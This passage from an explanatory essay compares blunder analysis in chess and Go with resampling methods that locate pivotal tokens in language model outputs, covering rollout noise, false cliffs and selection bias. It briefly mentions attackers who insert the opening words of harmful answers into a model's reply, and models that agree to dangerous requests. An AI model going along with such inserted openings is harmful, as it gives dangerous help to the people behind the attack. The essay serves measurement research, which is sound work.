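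In games where each player had three minutes in total, the time remaining made surprisingly little difference to the blunder rate until only about ten seconds were left. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even when Anderson and colleagues compared players in the same position, probably because players take longer when they don't know what to do.

Anderson and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict whether an amateur's move would be a blunder, using a sample in which half the moves were blunders.

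| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 50% |
| Time left | 53% |
| Ratings of both players | 55% |
| Blunder potential | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
| Difficulty, ratings and time | 75% |

The extra measures of difficulty count the blunders the opponent could make in reply. If the opponent would find it hard to punish a bad move, the player may also find it hard to see that the move is bad.

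Skill matters once the position is fixed. Within each of 25 common positions, the player's rating alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy, and the time left alone with 54%. In most positions that Anderson and colleagues examined this way, stronger players blundered less often, but in a few they blundered more often. So the position largely determines how likely a blunder is, as a prompt does for a harmful reply, but it doesn't explain why one player blunders there and another doesn't.

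Blunder potential uses the tablebase's perfect knowledge, so a player at the board couldn't calculate it. When Anderson and colleagues showed 720 chess players pairs of positions and asked which one had led to a blunder, the players were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the classifier. The result also comes from positions with six pieces, which occur only at the end of a game, when many games have already been decided.

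### Predicting blunders in the rest of the game

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used the 10-point rule to extend this kind of prediction to full-sized positions. They also built Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict a human player's next move. Each was trained on 12 million Lichess games by players in a narrow range of ratings. Maia chose the same move as the human up to 53% of the time, compared with at most 46% for the tested versions of Leela, a neural-network engine, and 41% for Stockfish. Each network did best on players close to the level it had learned from. Letting Maia search ahead made its predictions worse, presumably because a search looks for the best move and people often miss it.

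Maia's developers trained a separate network to predict blunders, because Maia itself did much worse at that task. The training data contained 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. The test data contained 9 million of each, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The network was right 67.7% of the time when it had only the position, and 71.7% when it also had the players' ratings, the time left and Stockfish's score.

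The engine's score may account for much of the gain, since a player with a 5% chance of winning can't lose 10 percentage points. The result therefore may not contradict Anderson and colleagues, who found that ratings and time added nothing.

In a second test, the networks predicted whether more than 10% of the players who faced a position had blundered, using only positions that had come up more than ten times. The best network reached 76.9%. A group's behavior is easier to predict because individual luck averages out. However, nearly all these positions come from the start or end of a game, since positions in between rarely repeat.

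### Moments when a blunder was possible

A critical moment is a position where a player could easily blunder, whether or not they do. A graph of the engine's score shows only the blunders that were played, because the score stays flat when a player finds the one saving move. Blunder potential is one measure of critical moments, but it requires knowing which moves are blunders.

Barthelemy (2023), in *Statistical analysis of chess games*, uses a simpler measure, the gap between the engine's scores for the best move and the second-best:

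$$\Delta = E_0 - E_1$$

The player has at least two good options when the gap is small, but only one when it is large. Barthelemy found that games alternate between quiet stretches, where the gap stays small, and volatile ones, where it swings widely. He calls the start of a volatile stretch a tipping point.

In the second game of the 2023 world championship match between Ding Liren and Ian Nepomniachtchi, for example, Ding's best option on his thirteenth move was worth +19 centipawns and his second-best was worth −58. The gap was 77, compared with a typical gap of about 10. Ding chose neither, playing a move worth −65, and lost the game. But by the Lichess formula, that move lowered his chance of winning only from 52% to 44%, so it isn't a blunder under the 10-point rule.

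Across about 100 fast games between top players and 100 between engines, the gaps followed a power law, with frequency proportional to $\Delta^{-1.84}$. Gaps above 100 centipawns are therefore about a seventh as common as gaps above 10. If gaps clustered around a typical size, as people's heights do, gaps ten times that size would almost never occur. Barthelemy concludes that tipping points are fairly frequent and largely determine the result.

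The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. He didn't measure how often the player missed the best move when the gap was large, or how often the result depended on it. The gaps are also measured in centipawns, so some of the largest may come from games that were already won.

A position with a large gap isn't necessarily dangerous, either. If the opponent has just captured a piece, recapturing is often the only good move and an obvious one. Barthelemy left out exchanges of pieces for this reason. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that human moves became easier to predict as the gap in winning chances between the two best moves grew, which suggests that the only good move is often easy to see. A position with a small gap can also be dangerous. If two of 30 moves are equally good and the other 28 lose, the gap is zero but the blunder potential is 0.93.

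### Fragile positions

Barthelemy's second measure needs no engine. In *Fragility of Chess positions* (2024), he draws each position as a network in which the pieces are points and an arrow runs from each piece to every piece it attacks or defends. A piece is central if many of the shortest routes between other pieces pass through it. The fragility score adds up the centrality $g(p)$ of every piece $p$ that is under attack:

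$$F = \sum_p g(p)\,a(p)$$

Here $a(p)$ is 1 if the piece is under attack and 0 otherwise. A high score means one capture could set off a chain of exchanges and transform the position.

In 20,685 games, nearly all by famous players, the fragility score typically peaked around move 15 or 16, about 30% of the way through. The central piece under attack was a pawn in about 60% of games and a knight in about 20%. On average, fragility built up over about 8 moves before the peak and lasted for up to 15 moves after it. The average curve was almost identical for every human player, from Paul Morphy in the nineteenth century to Magnus Carlsen. In Stockfish's games against other engines, fragility lasted much longer.

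These figures are averages, and some games look quite different. Lining up the games at their highest point guarantees a peak in the average curve, so the interesting part is how gradually the curve rises and falls.

Barthelemy argues that the peak is often a turning point. In a sample of 1,000 games, Stockfish's scores before the peak averaged 30 centipawns, with a spread of about 70, and large leads mostly appeared after it. But leads grow as a game goes on, so splitting the games at any point around move 16 would probably show a similar contrast. Comparing the peak with a random move from the same stage would be a better test.

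He also compared the peaks with the celebrated moves in nine famous games. In five of them, the peak came within three half-moves (single turns by one player) of a celebrated move. In the other four, it was 8 to 28 half-moves away. Fragility seems reasonably good for finding when a game gets tense, but poor for finding the move that decides it.

### Win rate and points in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who controls more territory wins. Engines such as KataGo estimate a player's chance of winning, called the win rate, and expected lead in points. An error can be measured by its win-rate loss, which is the win rate after the engine's preferred move minus the win rate after the move played, or by its point loss, which is the same difference in expected lead.

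Point loss becomes misleading once a player is clearly winning. A player with a 30-point lead can give up five points to make the position safer and still be almost certain to win. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) describes a player, probably cheating with an engine, who lost only 0.16 points per move on average up to move 61, when the win rate reached 98%. After that, the player lost more points per move.

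In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) examined 200 recent games between professionals and 200 from computer tournaments, counting any loss of more than 3 points as an error. The programs appeared to make errors on 21.0% of moves and the professionals on 5.0%. The programs' rate was higher because they kept playing after the game was decided, when the winner no longer needed points and the loser had nothing to lose by desperate attacks.

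Cerioli and colleagues then followed each game only until one side's win rate first passed 90%. The error rate fell to 2.1% for the programs and 4.4% for the professionals. In games that were still close, the professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves (each stone counts as a move), but erred on 5 to 10% of moves between 80 and 150 and nearly 15% around move 180. Cerioli and colleagues suggest complexity, fatigue and time pressure as possible reasons.

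Average win-rate loss follows a different pattern, rising until the middle of the game and then falling. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) found this in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, which used the engine Leela Zero to evaluate 1.36 million moves by Korean professionals. They think players find good moves more easily near the end because there are fewer moves to choose from. Another likely reason is that many games are decided by then, so a bad move can't lower the win rate much. Cerioli and colleagues removed those games and found that errors kept rising, although games that are still close after 170 moves may be unusually difficult.

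In Go, as in chess, tense moments and large changes in win rate often come at different times. Cerioli and colleagues also measured tension, meaning how strongly the fates of groups of stones and disputed areas depend on one another. In 70 games between the program AlphaGo and professionals, the largest change in win rate came on average about 48 moves before tension peaked. Part of this gap may arise because tension peaks at a similar stage in most games. The win rate also can change less later in the game if one side is already far ahead.

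### Seventy years of professional moves

The largest of these studies, *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), measured how the quality of play changed over time. It used KataGo to score 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021, simulating 10,000 continuations for each move. Each move's score, called the Decision Quality Index, is 100 minus the win-rate loss in percentage points. The study covered only the first 60 moves of each game.

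Professional Go players chose the same move as KataGo about 40% of the time. The quality of their moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong Go programs became publicly available in 2017. Moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points on average, and by about 1.1 for the first move in each game that departed from all earlier recorded games. At 0.6 points per move, the improvement adds up to 18 points over a player's first 30 moves, a considerable advantage for an opening.

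Moves that differed from KataGo's choice also got better, so the players weren't just memorising the engine's moves. The yearly trend is based on each player's median move, which a few terrible moves would barely affect, so typical opening moves must have improved, not just the worst ones.

*PGD* (2022), a study of another large collection of professional games, also found that average win-rate and point losses fell quickly after AlphaGo, and that stronger players had smaller losses. In the Korean games, however, the improvement came mostly in the first 50 moves. Losses changed little between moves 51 and 140, where they were largest.

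### A few large errors or many small ones

A sizeable minority of moves, rather than one or two, seem to decide professional Go games, although large errors account for a disproportionately large share of the lost win rate. The best evidence is the distribution of win-rate losses in the Korean games, where the median loss was 1.68 percentage points and the mean was 3.49. A quarter of moves lost more than 4.51 points, and another quarter lost less than 0.39.

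These figures limit how evenly the losses can be spread. The better half of the moves can account for at most 15% of the total loss, and the worst quarter must account for at least 53%. But a quarter of a typical 216-move game is 54 moves, which is more than a few. We can't tell from the quartiles how much of the loss comes from the two or three worst moves in each game, and some of the small losses will be noise in the engine's estimates.

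Most of these losses are cancelled out by the opponent's own. A player who loses 3.49 percentage points a move over 108 moves gives up about 377 points in a game, over seven times the 50 points that separate an even position from a lost one. A single large loss needn't decide the game, because both players may have many more.

Winners lost less per move on average than losers, but the average difference would be about the same whether the winner played slightly better throughout or one move decided the game. The winner's chance goes from about 50% to 100%, so the loser must give up about 50 percentage points more in total. Over 108 moves, that averages 0.46 points more per move, however the losses are spread.

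Shin and colleagues analyzed the case of a 13-year-old professional who admitted to using an engine in an online tournament match in 2020. Her median loss over the first 50 moves was 0.60 points, compared with 0.75 in her other matches, so her typical move was only slightly better. Her mean loss fell much more, from 2.35 to 1.02, because she made fewer large errors. This is only one match, but it suggests that large errors are the main difference between a professional and an engine.

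Point losses show a similar pattern. At an error rate of 5.0%, the two players in a professional game together make about ten errors of more than 3 points in the first 200 moves. The games that Cerioli and colleagues studied ended with a median lead of 12.4 points. Four or five errors of just over 3 points would produce that lead if the opponent's errors didn't offset them, and so would a single large error.

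The choice of average can also hide a decisive move. Lichess gives each chess move an accuracy score that falls as the loss in winning chances grows. Suppose one player makes 39 perfect moves and one that loses 50 percentage points of winning chances, while another loses 1.25 points on each of 40 moves. Both lose 50 points in total. By Lichess's formula, the first player's average accuracy is 97.7% and the second's is 94.5%, so the player who made the decisive mistake scores higher. A harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low scores, lowers the first player's score to 79% and leaves the second's at 94.5%. Lichess includes a harmonic mean in its accuracy score for a whole game, partly because a simple average can mislead after a single blunder.

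Thresholds can have the opposite effect and hide accumulated losses. A chess player who loses 9 percentage points on each of five moves goes from an even position to a 5% chance of winning without a blunder under the 10-point rule. With exact results, though, every change falls on a single move. If perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw, every won game must contain at least one move that turned a draw into a loss, even if the loser's position had been getting harder to defend for 20 moves. Lin and colleagues' critical tokens can likewise come at the end of a gradual decline.

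## How far the comparison with chess and Go holds

In both engine analysis and resampling, an analyst takes a finished record, scores the situation after every choice, and looks for large changes in the score. The parts of the two methods correspond fairly well, but none match exactly.

| Chess or Go | Text | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Prefix | Different moves can lead to the same position, but different wording always makes a different prefix |
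| Move | Token | A game has dozens of moves, a long trace thousands of tokens |
| Engine evaluation | Share of rollouts that succeed, or that do harm | An engine looks for the best play, while rollouts follow the model's habits |
| Blunder | Harmful swing | A blunder only makes things worse, while swings go both ways |
| Blunder potential | Probability of drawing a token that would change the outcome | Blunder potential counts all legal moves equally |

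Anderson and colleagues could count moves equally because a chess position usually has only a few dozen. A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and nearly all of them are nonsense at any given point, so counting them equally would make every prefix look hopeless. The hazard that Bigelow and colleagues use avoids this by weighting each alternative by its probability.

### Best play and the model's own play

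The most important difference is in what the score assumes about the future. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions, has a formula for each case. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives every possible next token $w$ a probability after the prefix $s$. Let $Q_\pi(s,w)$ be the chance of success once $w$ is in place, if the same policy writes everything that follows. As with $H_t$, the value of the prefix is then an average over the next token:

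$$V_\pi(s) = \sum_w \pi(w \mid s)\, Q_\pi(s,w)$$

The difference $Q_\pi(s,w) - V_\pi(s)$ is called the advantage of $w$. It can be positive or negative but averages zero under the policy, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. If the policy is the language model, $V_\pi$ is the success probability and the advantage is the swing. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) applies the same definitions to whole lines of mathematical reasoning.

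For best play, a maximum replaces the average:

$$V^*(s) = \max_w Q^*(s,w), \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q^*(s,w) - V^*(s) \le 0$$

$Q^*$ assumes that every later choice is also the best one, so no move can raise the value. In a two-player game, the maximum alternates with a minimum. Engines only approximate $V^*$, so a score may rise after a move the engine had underrated, but the rise only corrects the estimate.

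Backgammon has both kinds of change, because each turn consists of a dice roll and then a choice. Zare (2000) separates the two in *A Measure of Luck*. Suppose a player's expected winnings are 0.3, a good roll raises them to 0.5 with the best move, and the player then picks a move worth 0.4. The luck was +0.2 and the error was 0.1. Luck averages zero over the possible rolls, but an error always lowers expected winnings.

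A sampled token is more like a dice roll than a player's choice of move, except that the network sets the odds. Resampling therefore doesn't measure error separately from luck. If a model writes the same wrong formula in 999 runs out of 1,000, an engine for mathematics would mark a blunder every time, but the success probability would hardly change at the formula because it was already low. Zare makes the same point about dice when he says that a position sure to look bad after the next roll is already bad.

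### A small tree

Here is an invented case where the two scores disagree. A model has to report a figure, and its next word is either "Calculate" or "Search". It can't do both. A flawless calculation always gives the right figure, but this model calculates correctly only 30% of the time. Searching is easy, but the database has the right figure only 90% of the time, and nothing the model writes can change that. The model writes "Calculate" with probability 1/6 and "Search" with probability 5/6.

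Before the model writes the word, its own chance of success is $\tfrac{1}{6} \times 0.3 + \tfrac{5}{6} \times 0.9 = 0.8$. With the best continuation, the chance is 1, because a flawless calculation is possible.

| Next word | Success with the best continuation | Change from 1.0 | Success with the model's own continuation | Change from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Calculate" | 1.0 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
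| "Search" | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | +0.1 |

"Calculate" does not reduce the chance of success under the best continuation, but it lowers the model's own chance from 0.8 to 0.3. "Search" is an error under the best continuation, but it raises the model's own chance from 0.8 to 0.9. The changes in the model's own chance of success must average zero, and they do, since $\tfrac{1}{6} \times (-0.5) + \tfrac{5}{6} \times 0.1 = 0$. To explain why this model failed on a particular run, we need to use its chance of success under its own continuation.

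The example includes a database because, without some chance event outside the model, best play is almost useless for judging text. A perfect writer can recover from nearly any bad start by writing that it was wrong and starting again, so $V^*$ stays at 1 until the final answer, and a perfect engine would find no errors in most failed solutions. The same problem arises with harm, because either a refusal or something dangerous could follow almost any prefix. The lowest possible harm probability is therefore 0 until the harmful text has been written, while the highest is 1 nearly everywhere.

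Some researchers use a score that lies between the two. They sample $K$ rollouts and count a step as good if at least one succeeds, which happens with probability $1-(1-p)^K$ when each rollout succeeds with probability $p$. With eight rollouts, the fall from 0.8 to 0.3 becomes one from almost 1 to 0.94, and with 64 it disappears. In the models that Ko and colleagues tested, some of the fall remained. With 64 attempts, they found a right answer 100% of the time just before the first cliff in a failed solution and 86% of the time on average after it. Even so, a score that requires only one success in 64 hides most of a cliff's effect on a single attempt.

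### It matters who plays on

Chess players run into this problem when they study their own games. According to the blog post *How To Use AI To Get Better At Chess*, Stockfish suggests "a lot of lines you could have played if you were it". Stockfish's documentation equates a score of 0.0 with an almost certain draw, which is reasonable for very strong engines but not for amateurs. The Lichess formula partly allows for this because it was fitted to human games. But it gives positions with the same score the same winning chance, whether the right plan is obvious or requires ten difficult moves in a row.

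*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters by pairing strong chess engines with a version of Maia, a network that imitates human players, trained on games by fairly weak amateurs. Before each move, a coin toss decided which partner made it, and the two could not consult. One engine chose its moves by averaging over who might play the next two turns. Its team scored 66.5% against a team of Leela and Maia, although the same engine scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess.

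By a strong engine's evaluation, Leela's opponent played slightly worse moves than Leela, losing an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chances per move compared with 1.16. But its Maia partner lost only 3.37 points per move, while the Maia on Leela's team lost 4.21. So moves that look worse under best play led to better results when a weaker player had to continue from them. Part of the advantage came from setting traps for the opposing Maia, and a model writing alone has no opponent to trap.

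Maia could also provide a much closer chess equivalent of the harm probability than Stockfish does. One would have Maia play both sides from a given position to the end of the game many times, at the players' own ratings, and average the results. Maia would have to draw its moves at random from its predicted probabilities, since always choosing the most likely move would be like greedy decoding. A good move can raise this score, as "Search" did in the example, by leading to a position that people of that strength handle well.

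Maia would still be a stand-in for the people who played the game. A grandmaster can't replay the same position 64 times with no memory of the earlier attempts. The language model that wrote a text can continue it from any point as often as the budget allows, so in this respect the evidence about text is better than anything available for human chess.

It also means that researchers shouldn't resample with a different model, even one of about the same ability. When Hamade and colleagues replaced the generic Maia partners with imitations of 23 individual players, but still used a generic Maia to predict them, the engine's median score was only 53.3%. Engines designed for Maia lost when paired with a version of Stockfish weakened to Maia's level.

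With language models, changing the writer can completely change the value of a prefix. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) reports that as little as 20% of a stronger model's reasoning can enable a weaker model to solve problems it previously couldn't. A writer can also be too strong or too weak for its success rate to be informative. Setlur and colleagues point out that a very capable model succeeds from almost any step, so its success rate is the same before and after a line that only restates the question. A very weak model's success rate is equally uninformative because it fails from almost any step.

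### Punishing and correcting errors

A chess player can't take a move back, so after a blunder the game-theoretic value recovers only if the opponent also errs, and a good opponent won't. A model writing alone has no opponent and can retract a mistake at any time, as Qwen3-4B did after two cliffs. A false statement therefore needn't lower the model's chance of success, which can also fall without one.

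Research on process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution, shows that the outcomes of rollouts can be a poor guide to whether a step is correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) labelled a step correct if at least one rollout from it reached the right answer. These labels agreed with human judgements on only 61 to 67% of steps, depending on the model that wrote the rollouts. Some wrong steps passed because the model later corrected them, and some correct steps failed because it made a mistake further on. Xie and colleagues then used a language model to identify rollouts that explicitly corrected the step, and stopped counting those as successes. With the better of the two language models tested for this task, agreement with human judgements rose to between 67 and 71%.

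Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found the same weakness in models trained on such labels. They labelled 860,000 solutions once with rollouts and once with a language model as judge, then tested how well the trained models located the first error in new solutions. The model trained on rollout labels scored 40.1 out of 100, and the model trained on the judge's labels scored 46.5. A model trained on a smaller set of human labels, for different solutions, scored 56.5. Zhang and colleagues explain that rollouts estimate future success, whereas the test requires judging whether the present step is right.

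Estimating future success is the right way to find where an output was decided. But unlike chess blunders, large swings in this estimate are not necessarily errors.

Text has an opponent only when an attacker can insert words into a model's reply, as Qi and colleagues did with the openings of harmful answers. The attacker will choose the words that do the most damage, so the calculation should take a maximum over tokens where the attacker chooses, but still an average where the model chooses.

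### Positions, results and length

Two different orders of moves can lead to the same chess position, and best play from there is the same, apart from minor rules such as those about repeated positions. An engine therefore doesn't need to know the earlier moves. A language model's input still includes the exact wording of the earlier text, and Bigelow and colleagues found forks at choices as slight as "that" or "who". Human chess is in between, since McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues included the game's earlier moves in the input to Maia, their model of human play, to improve its predictions.

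Anderson and colleagues could pool data from many players facing exactly the same choice, because some endgame positions occurred thousands of times in their records. A prefix of a few hundred tokens will almost never recur on its own, so researchers have to create the repetitions by resampling.

Checkmate is also much easier to recognise than harm. The rules of chess determine who won, but a judge has to decide whether a reply is harmful, so the point where the probability of harm jumps can depend on the judge's standard. Suppose a reply agrees to help with a dangerous request, then gives vague instructions that later become specific. A judge that flags any assistance would put the jump at the agreement, while one that flags only usable detail might put it where the specifics begin, if the model often stays vague after agreeing. Mathematics problems are closer to chess because they have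 a correct answer.

What counts as a large swing depends on the number of choices. If an outcome starts at 50%, the score is based on the players' own behaviour, and the movement is spread evenly over $n$ choices, then the identity for squared swings gives a typical change of $\sqrt{0.25/n}$ per choice. The typical change is 5.6 percentage points for a chess game of 80 half-moves that doesn't end in a draw, and 0.8 points for a trace of 4,000 tokens. A change of 10 points is therefore less than twice the typical size for a move, but almost 13 times the typical size for a token. A sentence may be a better counterpart of a move than a token is, since the traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, which is much closer to the length of a game.

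### What carries over

Methods for studying chess can also be used to study text, but findings about chess are not evidence about language models. For instance, the difficulty of a position predicted amateurs' blunders far better than their ratings did, but this doesn't show that the prompt matters more than the choice of model.

One useful method is to measure how dangerous a moment is separately from what happened there. For text, the expected squared swing does this:

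$$D(s) = \sum_w \pi(w \mid s)\,\bigl[Q_\pi(s,w) - V_\pi(s)\bigr]^2$$

For harm, $Q_\pi$ and $V_\pi$ are harm probabilities. Suppose that 5% of the time, a model opens its reply with a token that leads to harm in 90% of continuations, and that its other openings never lead to harm. The harm probability starts at 0.045, $D$ is about 0.038 at the first token, and the total of $D$ over the whole reply is $0.045 \times 0.955 \approx 0.043$. The first token therefore accounts for about 90% of the total.

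Yet in 95 runs out of 100, the harm probability only falls from 0.045 to 0 at that token, so a graph of the run would look flat. In those runs, the model is like a chess player who finds the only safe move. Researchers who collect only harmful outputs will find this token but won't learn how often the model avoids harm there. In safe outputs, they would miss it unless they also sampled continuations from the tokens the model didn't draw, as Bigelow and colleagues did.

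Chess analysis also compares the move played with the best one available. The same comparison works for tokens if the model then carries on in its own way:

$$R = \max_w Q_\pi(s,w) - Q_\pi(s,w_t)$$

Here $Q_\pi$ is again the chance of success, and $w_t$ is the token actually written. Ko and colleagues compare tokens similarly when they test the ten most likely candidates at a cliff. $R$ can be large where the swing is tiny. Suppose a model writes a wrong formula with probability 99.9% and then succeeds 10% of the time, but would succeed 90% of the time with the right one. Sampling makes almost no difference to the outcome there, but $R$ is 0.8, and a developer who trained the model to write the right formula could turn most of its failures on that problem into successes.

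## When a pivotal token is an artefact of measurement

The estimated probability of harm or success changes from one token to the next even when the true probability doesn't, and a large enough change looks like a pivotal token. More rollouts reduce this error, but they don't fix errors in how researchers chose the traces, drew the rollouts, labelled the outputs or measured the change. Chess analysts have faced most of these problems too, and have argued about some of them for twenty years.

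### False drops in a long trace

Ko and colleagues don't report how often chance alone produces a cliff under their threshold, but it can be estimated. Suppose the true success probability stays at 0.5 for a whole trace. With 64 rollouts at each position, the standard error of the difference between two positions is about 0.088, and the threshold is about $0.1 + 1.645 \times 0.088 = 0.245$, or 2.8 standard errors. Chance differences exceed that about 0.3% of the time, so a trace of 500 tokens will contain roughly 1.4 false cliffs on average. If the true probability is 0.9, the threshold is about 0.19, or 3.5 standard errors, and the rate falls to about 0.02%, or one false cliff in ten such traces. False cliffs are therefore most common where the outcome is still uncertain, which is also where one would look for real ones.

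This rate of 0.3% is high enough to explain the 207 or so deterministic cliffs, which can't be real. Chance would produce that many in about 70,000 near-certain tokens written while the model had about even odds of success. That is an average of only 43 such tokens in each of the 1,610 solutions.

Raising the fixed part of the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the false alarm rate to about one token in 20,000 when the success probability is 0.5. Most of the 202 cliffs that pass this stricter test are therefore probably real. But a stricter threshold also misses more real drops. Even with the fixed part at 0.1, a token that lowers the success probability from 0.6 to 0.4 would qualify only about 31% of the time.

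Measuring a drop again with new rollouts filters out false cliffs better than raising the threshold does. A token often passes the test because the estimate before it was too high by chance, or the estimate after it too low. New rollouts have new errors, equally likely to go either way, so on average a false cliff shows no drop the second time. In the four failed GSM1K solutions by Qwen3-4B that had a cliff, every cliff first appeared as a drop of at least 0.18, but the average drop on new rollouts was 0.02.

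Noise distorts the sum of squared swings even more. At a true probability of 0.5, estimating from 64 rollouts per position adds about 0.0078 to each squared swing, or 3.9 over 500 tokens, while the true sum can't exceed 0.25 on average. One can avoid this by splitting the rollouts at each position into two halves, estimating the swing from each half, and multiplying the two estimates instead of squaring one. The errors in the two halves are independent, so their product averages to zero.

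False alarms may also help explain why wider spacing finds fewer cliffs. When Ko and colleagues compared only every fourth position, they found just 41% of the cliffs. They attribute the shortfall to drops that recover within a few tokens. But a false cliff would usually disappear too, because the unlucky estimate that created it would fall between the positions compared.

The closest chess equivalent to rollouts is having an engine play itself many times from the same position. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) had a weakened Stockfish play 290 games from each of ten first moves for White, at each of three strength settings. A different move came first at every setting, but there was no reliable evidence that the best opening depended on the player's strength. In simulations where the openings' true winning rates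 had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the leader after 290 games was really the best only 44% of the time. Raising this to 80% took about 5,000 games per opening.

One first move, a pawn to d3, looked clearly weak. White won 40.0% of the games that opened with it, compared with 46.9% for the other nine moves, and the gap remained significant after correcting for the choice of the worst of ten moves. In new games, White won 37.4% with d3 and 40.0% with the other moves. The new result is compatible with no difference, but also with a gap as large as the first.

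Flick and colleagues also checked that their method could detect a known effect. In Connect Four, the centre column is the only winning first move under perfect play. The first player won 63% of games after opening there and 32 to 45% after opening in the other columns, so the method detected the advantage easily. A resampling study could run a similar check on a token with a known effect, such as COMPLY in the reply format that Ma and colleagues used.

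Testing many kinds of token at once causes the same problem as testing many positions. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) describes a test of 200 candidate tokens for effects on a model's performance. At the usual 5% level, about ten would pass by chance. Ten passed, and none survived a correction for the number of tests. However, all ten effects were in the same direction, which would happen by chance only about one time in 500. So some of those tokens probably matter, but we can't tell which ones from this test.

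### Smooth curves with a few sharp turns

If most of the jumps in a graph are noise, they should disappear with enough samples. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models. For Llama-3, they sampled 200 continuations for each plausible token at every position of a greedy trace. For a distilled reasoning model, which writes much longer traces, they did so at every sentence. The data set contained 1.77 billion tokens. For two questions, they increased the number of continuations to 1,000.

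The distribution of answers appears to jump throughout the trace when it is estimated from 20 samples, but with 1,000 it is smooth except at a few forks, where it changes sharply, sometimes at a single token. If the model were sensitive to every word, the jumps elsewhere would have remained.

In theory, the noise should fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. On logarithmic axes this is a line with a slope of −0.5, and the measured slope was −0.49. Independent samples have to behave like this whatever the model does, so the slope mainly confirms that the procedure works. The smoothness of the curves is more interesting, because it supports a version of the single-token view in which a few tokens matter and the rest hardly do. So far the evidence is limited to fairly short answers to multiple-choice questions.

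Smoothness also allows for fewer samples. Neighbouring positions usually have nearly the same distribution of answers, so pooling their rollouts reduces the number needed at each position. Bigelow and colleagues first run a change point search and cut the trace at each shift it finds. Within each segment, they average the counts from nearby positions, giving closer ones more weight. They never pool across a cut, since that would blur the shift. The table shows how many times more samples Llama-3 would have needed to reach the same accuracy without pooling.

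| Samples per position | Sampling at every token | Sampling at every fourth token |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Sampling at more widely spaced positions takes less compute but misses forks. The error here is the total variation distance between the estimate and the reference, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Within ten tokens of a fork, with 30 samples per position, the error was 0.07 at a spacing of 4 tokens, 0.09 at 8 and 0.16 at 16. It stayed near 0.16 at still wider spacings because the estimate had already missed the fork.

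Pooling works least well on the most important tokens. It improved the estimates around forks of at least 0.10, but made no difference at a threshold of 0.15 and was slightly worse than using the raw counts at 0.20. This is probably because the search sometimes puts the cut a token or two away from the real fork, so pooling mixes samples from both sides. The method's 90% intervals were also far too narrow, containing the reference value only 48 to 64% of the time. Pooling therefore seems better suited to finding candidates with little compute than to measuring them. Researchers can then measure each candidate using fresh, unpooled rollouts on either side of it.

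### Running the same measurement twice

A second run may give a different result even with the same random seeds. A processor rounds numbers slightly differently depending on which requests it handles together, and a tiny change in a probability can make the sampler draw another token. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the consequences on school mathematics problems. Where the two most likely tokens had similar probabilities, Matteson compared the success rate after the token in the trace with the rate after the alternative, usually with 4 to 16 continuations of each.

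Among the tokens for which some run found an effect, two identical runs that continued from the model's saved internal state disagreed 9 to 23% of the time on whether the effect was positive, negative or zero. Most researchers instead feed the text of the prefix back in, which raised the disagreement by another 14 to 28 percentage points. Nearly all of these were changes to or from zero, and the average effect didn't shift detectably. The list of tokens with large effects was much less stable than the average. For one model, 63% of the tokens on either list appeared on both for two identical runs, but only 34% did when Matteson fed the text back in.

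Software that fixes the order of the arithmetic made every run identical in the one configuration tested. This makes a result reproducible but no more accurate, because each run repeats the same lucky or unlucky draws. Rounding matters here mostly because it turns a rerun into a partly new sample, and with four continuations per token a new sample often gives a different answer. Using more continuations addresses the cause, which is the small sample. For Qwen2.5-7B, the overlap between the lists rose from 68% with four continuations per token to 90% with sixteen.

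Greedy continuations don't avoid the problem. When Matteson used a single greedy continuation per token, feeding the text back into the model changed the result for 40% of tokens. Tests that force in another token and continue greedily once, like those of Modenbach and of Ruan and colleagues, may be just as fragile.

### Traces chosen for how they ended

Every trace that ends in harm has to climb from $H_0$ to 1. Anyone who collects harmful traces will find upward swings in them, whatever the tokens are like. The size of the effect at one position follows from the expected squared swing $D$ at that position and the current harm probability $H$:

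$$\mathbb{E}[\text{swing} \mid \text{harmful end}] = \frac{D}{H}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{swing} \mid \text{safe end}] = -\frac{D}{1-H}$$

Suppose $H$ is 0.10 and the next token moves it to 0.15 or 0.05 with equal chance, so $D$ is 0.0025. The average swing over all runs is zero. But runs that end in harm contain the upward token three times out of four, so their average swing is +0.025, compared with −0.003 for safe runs. A researcher who looked only at harmful traces would wrongly conclude that tokens at this position tend to make harm more likely.

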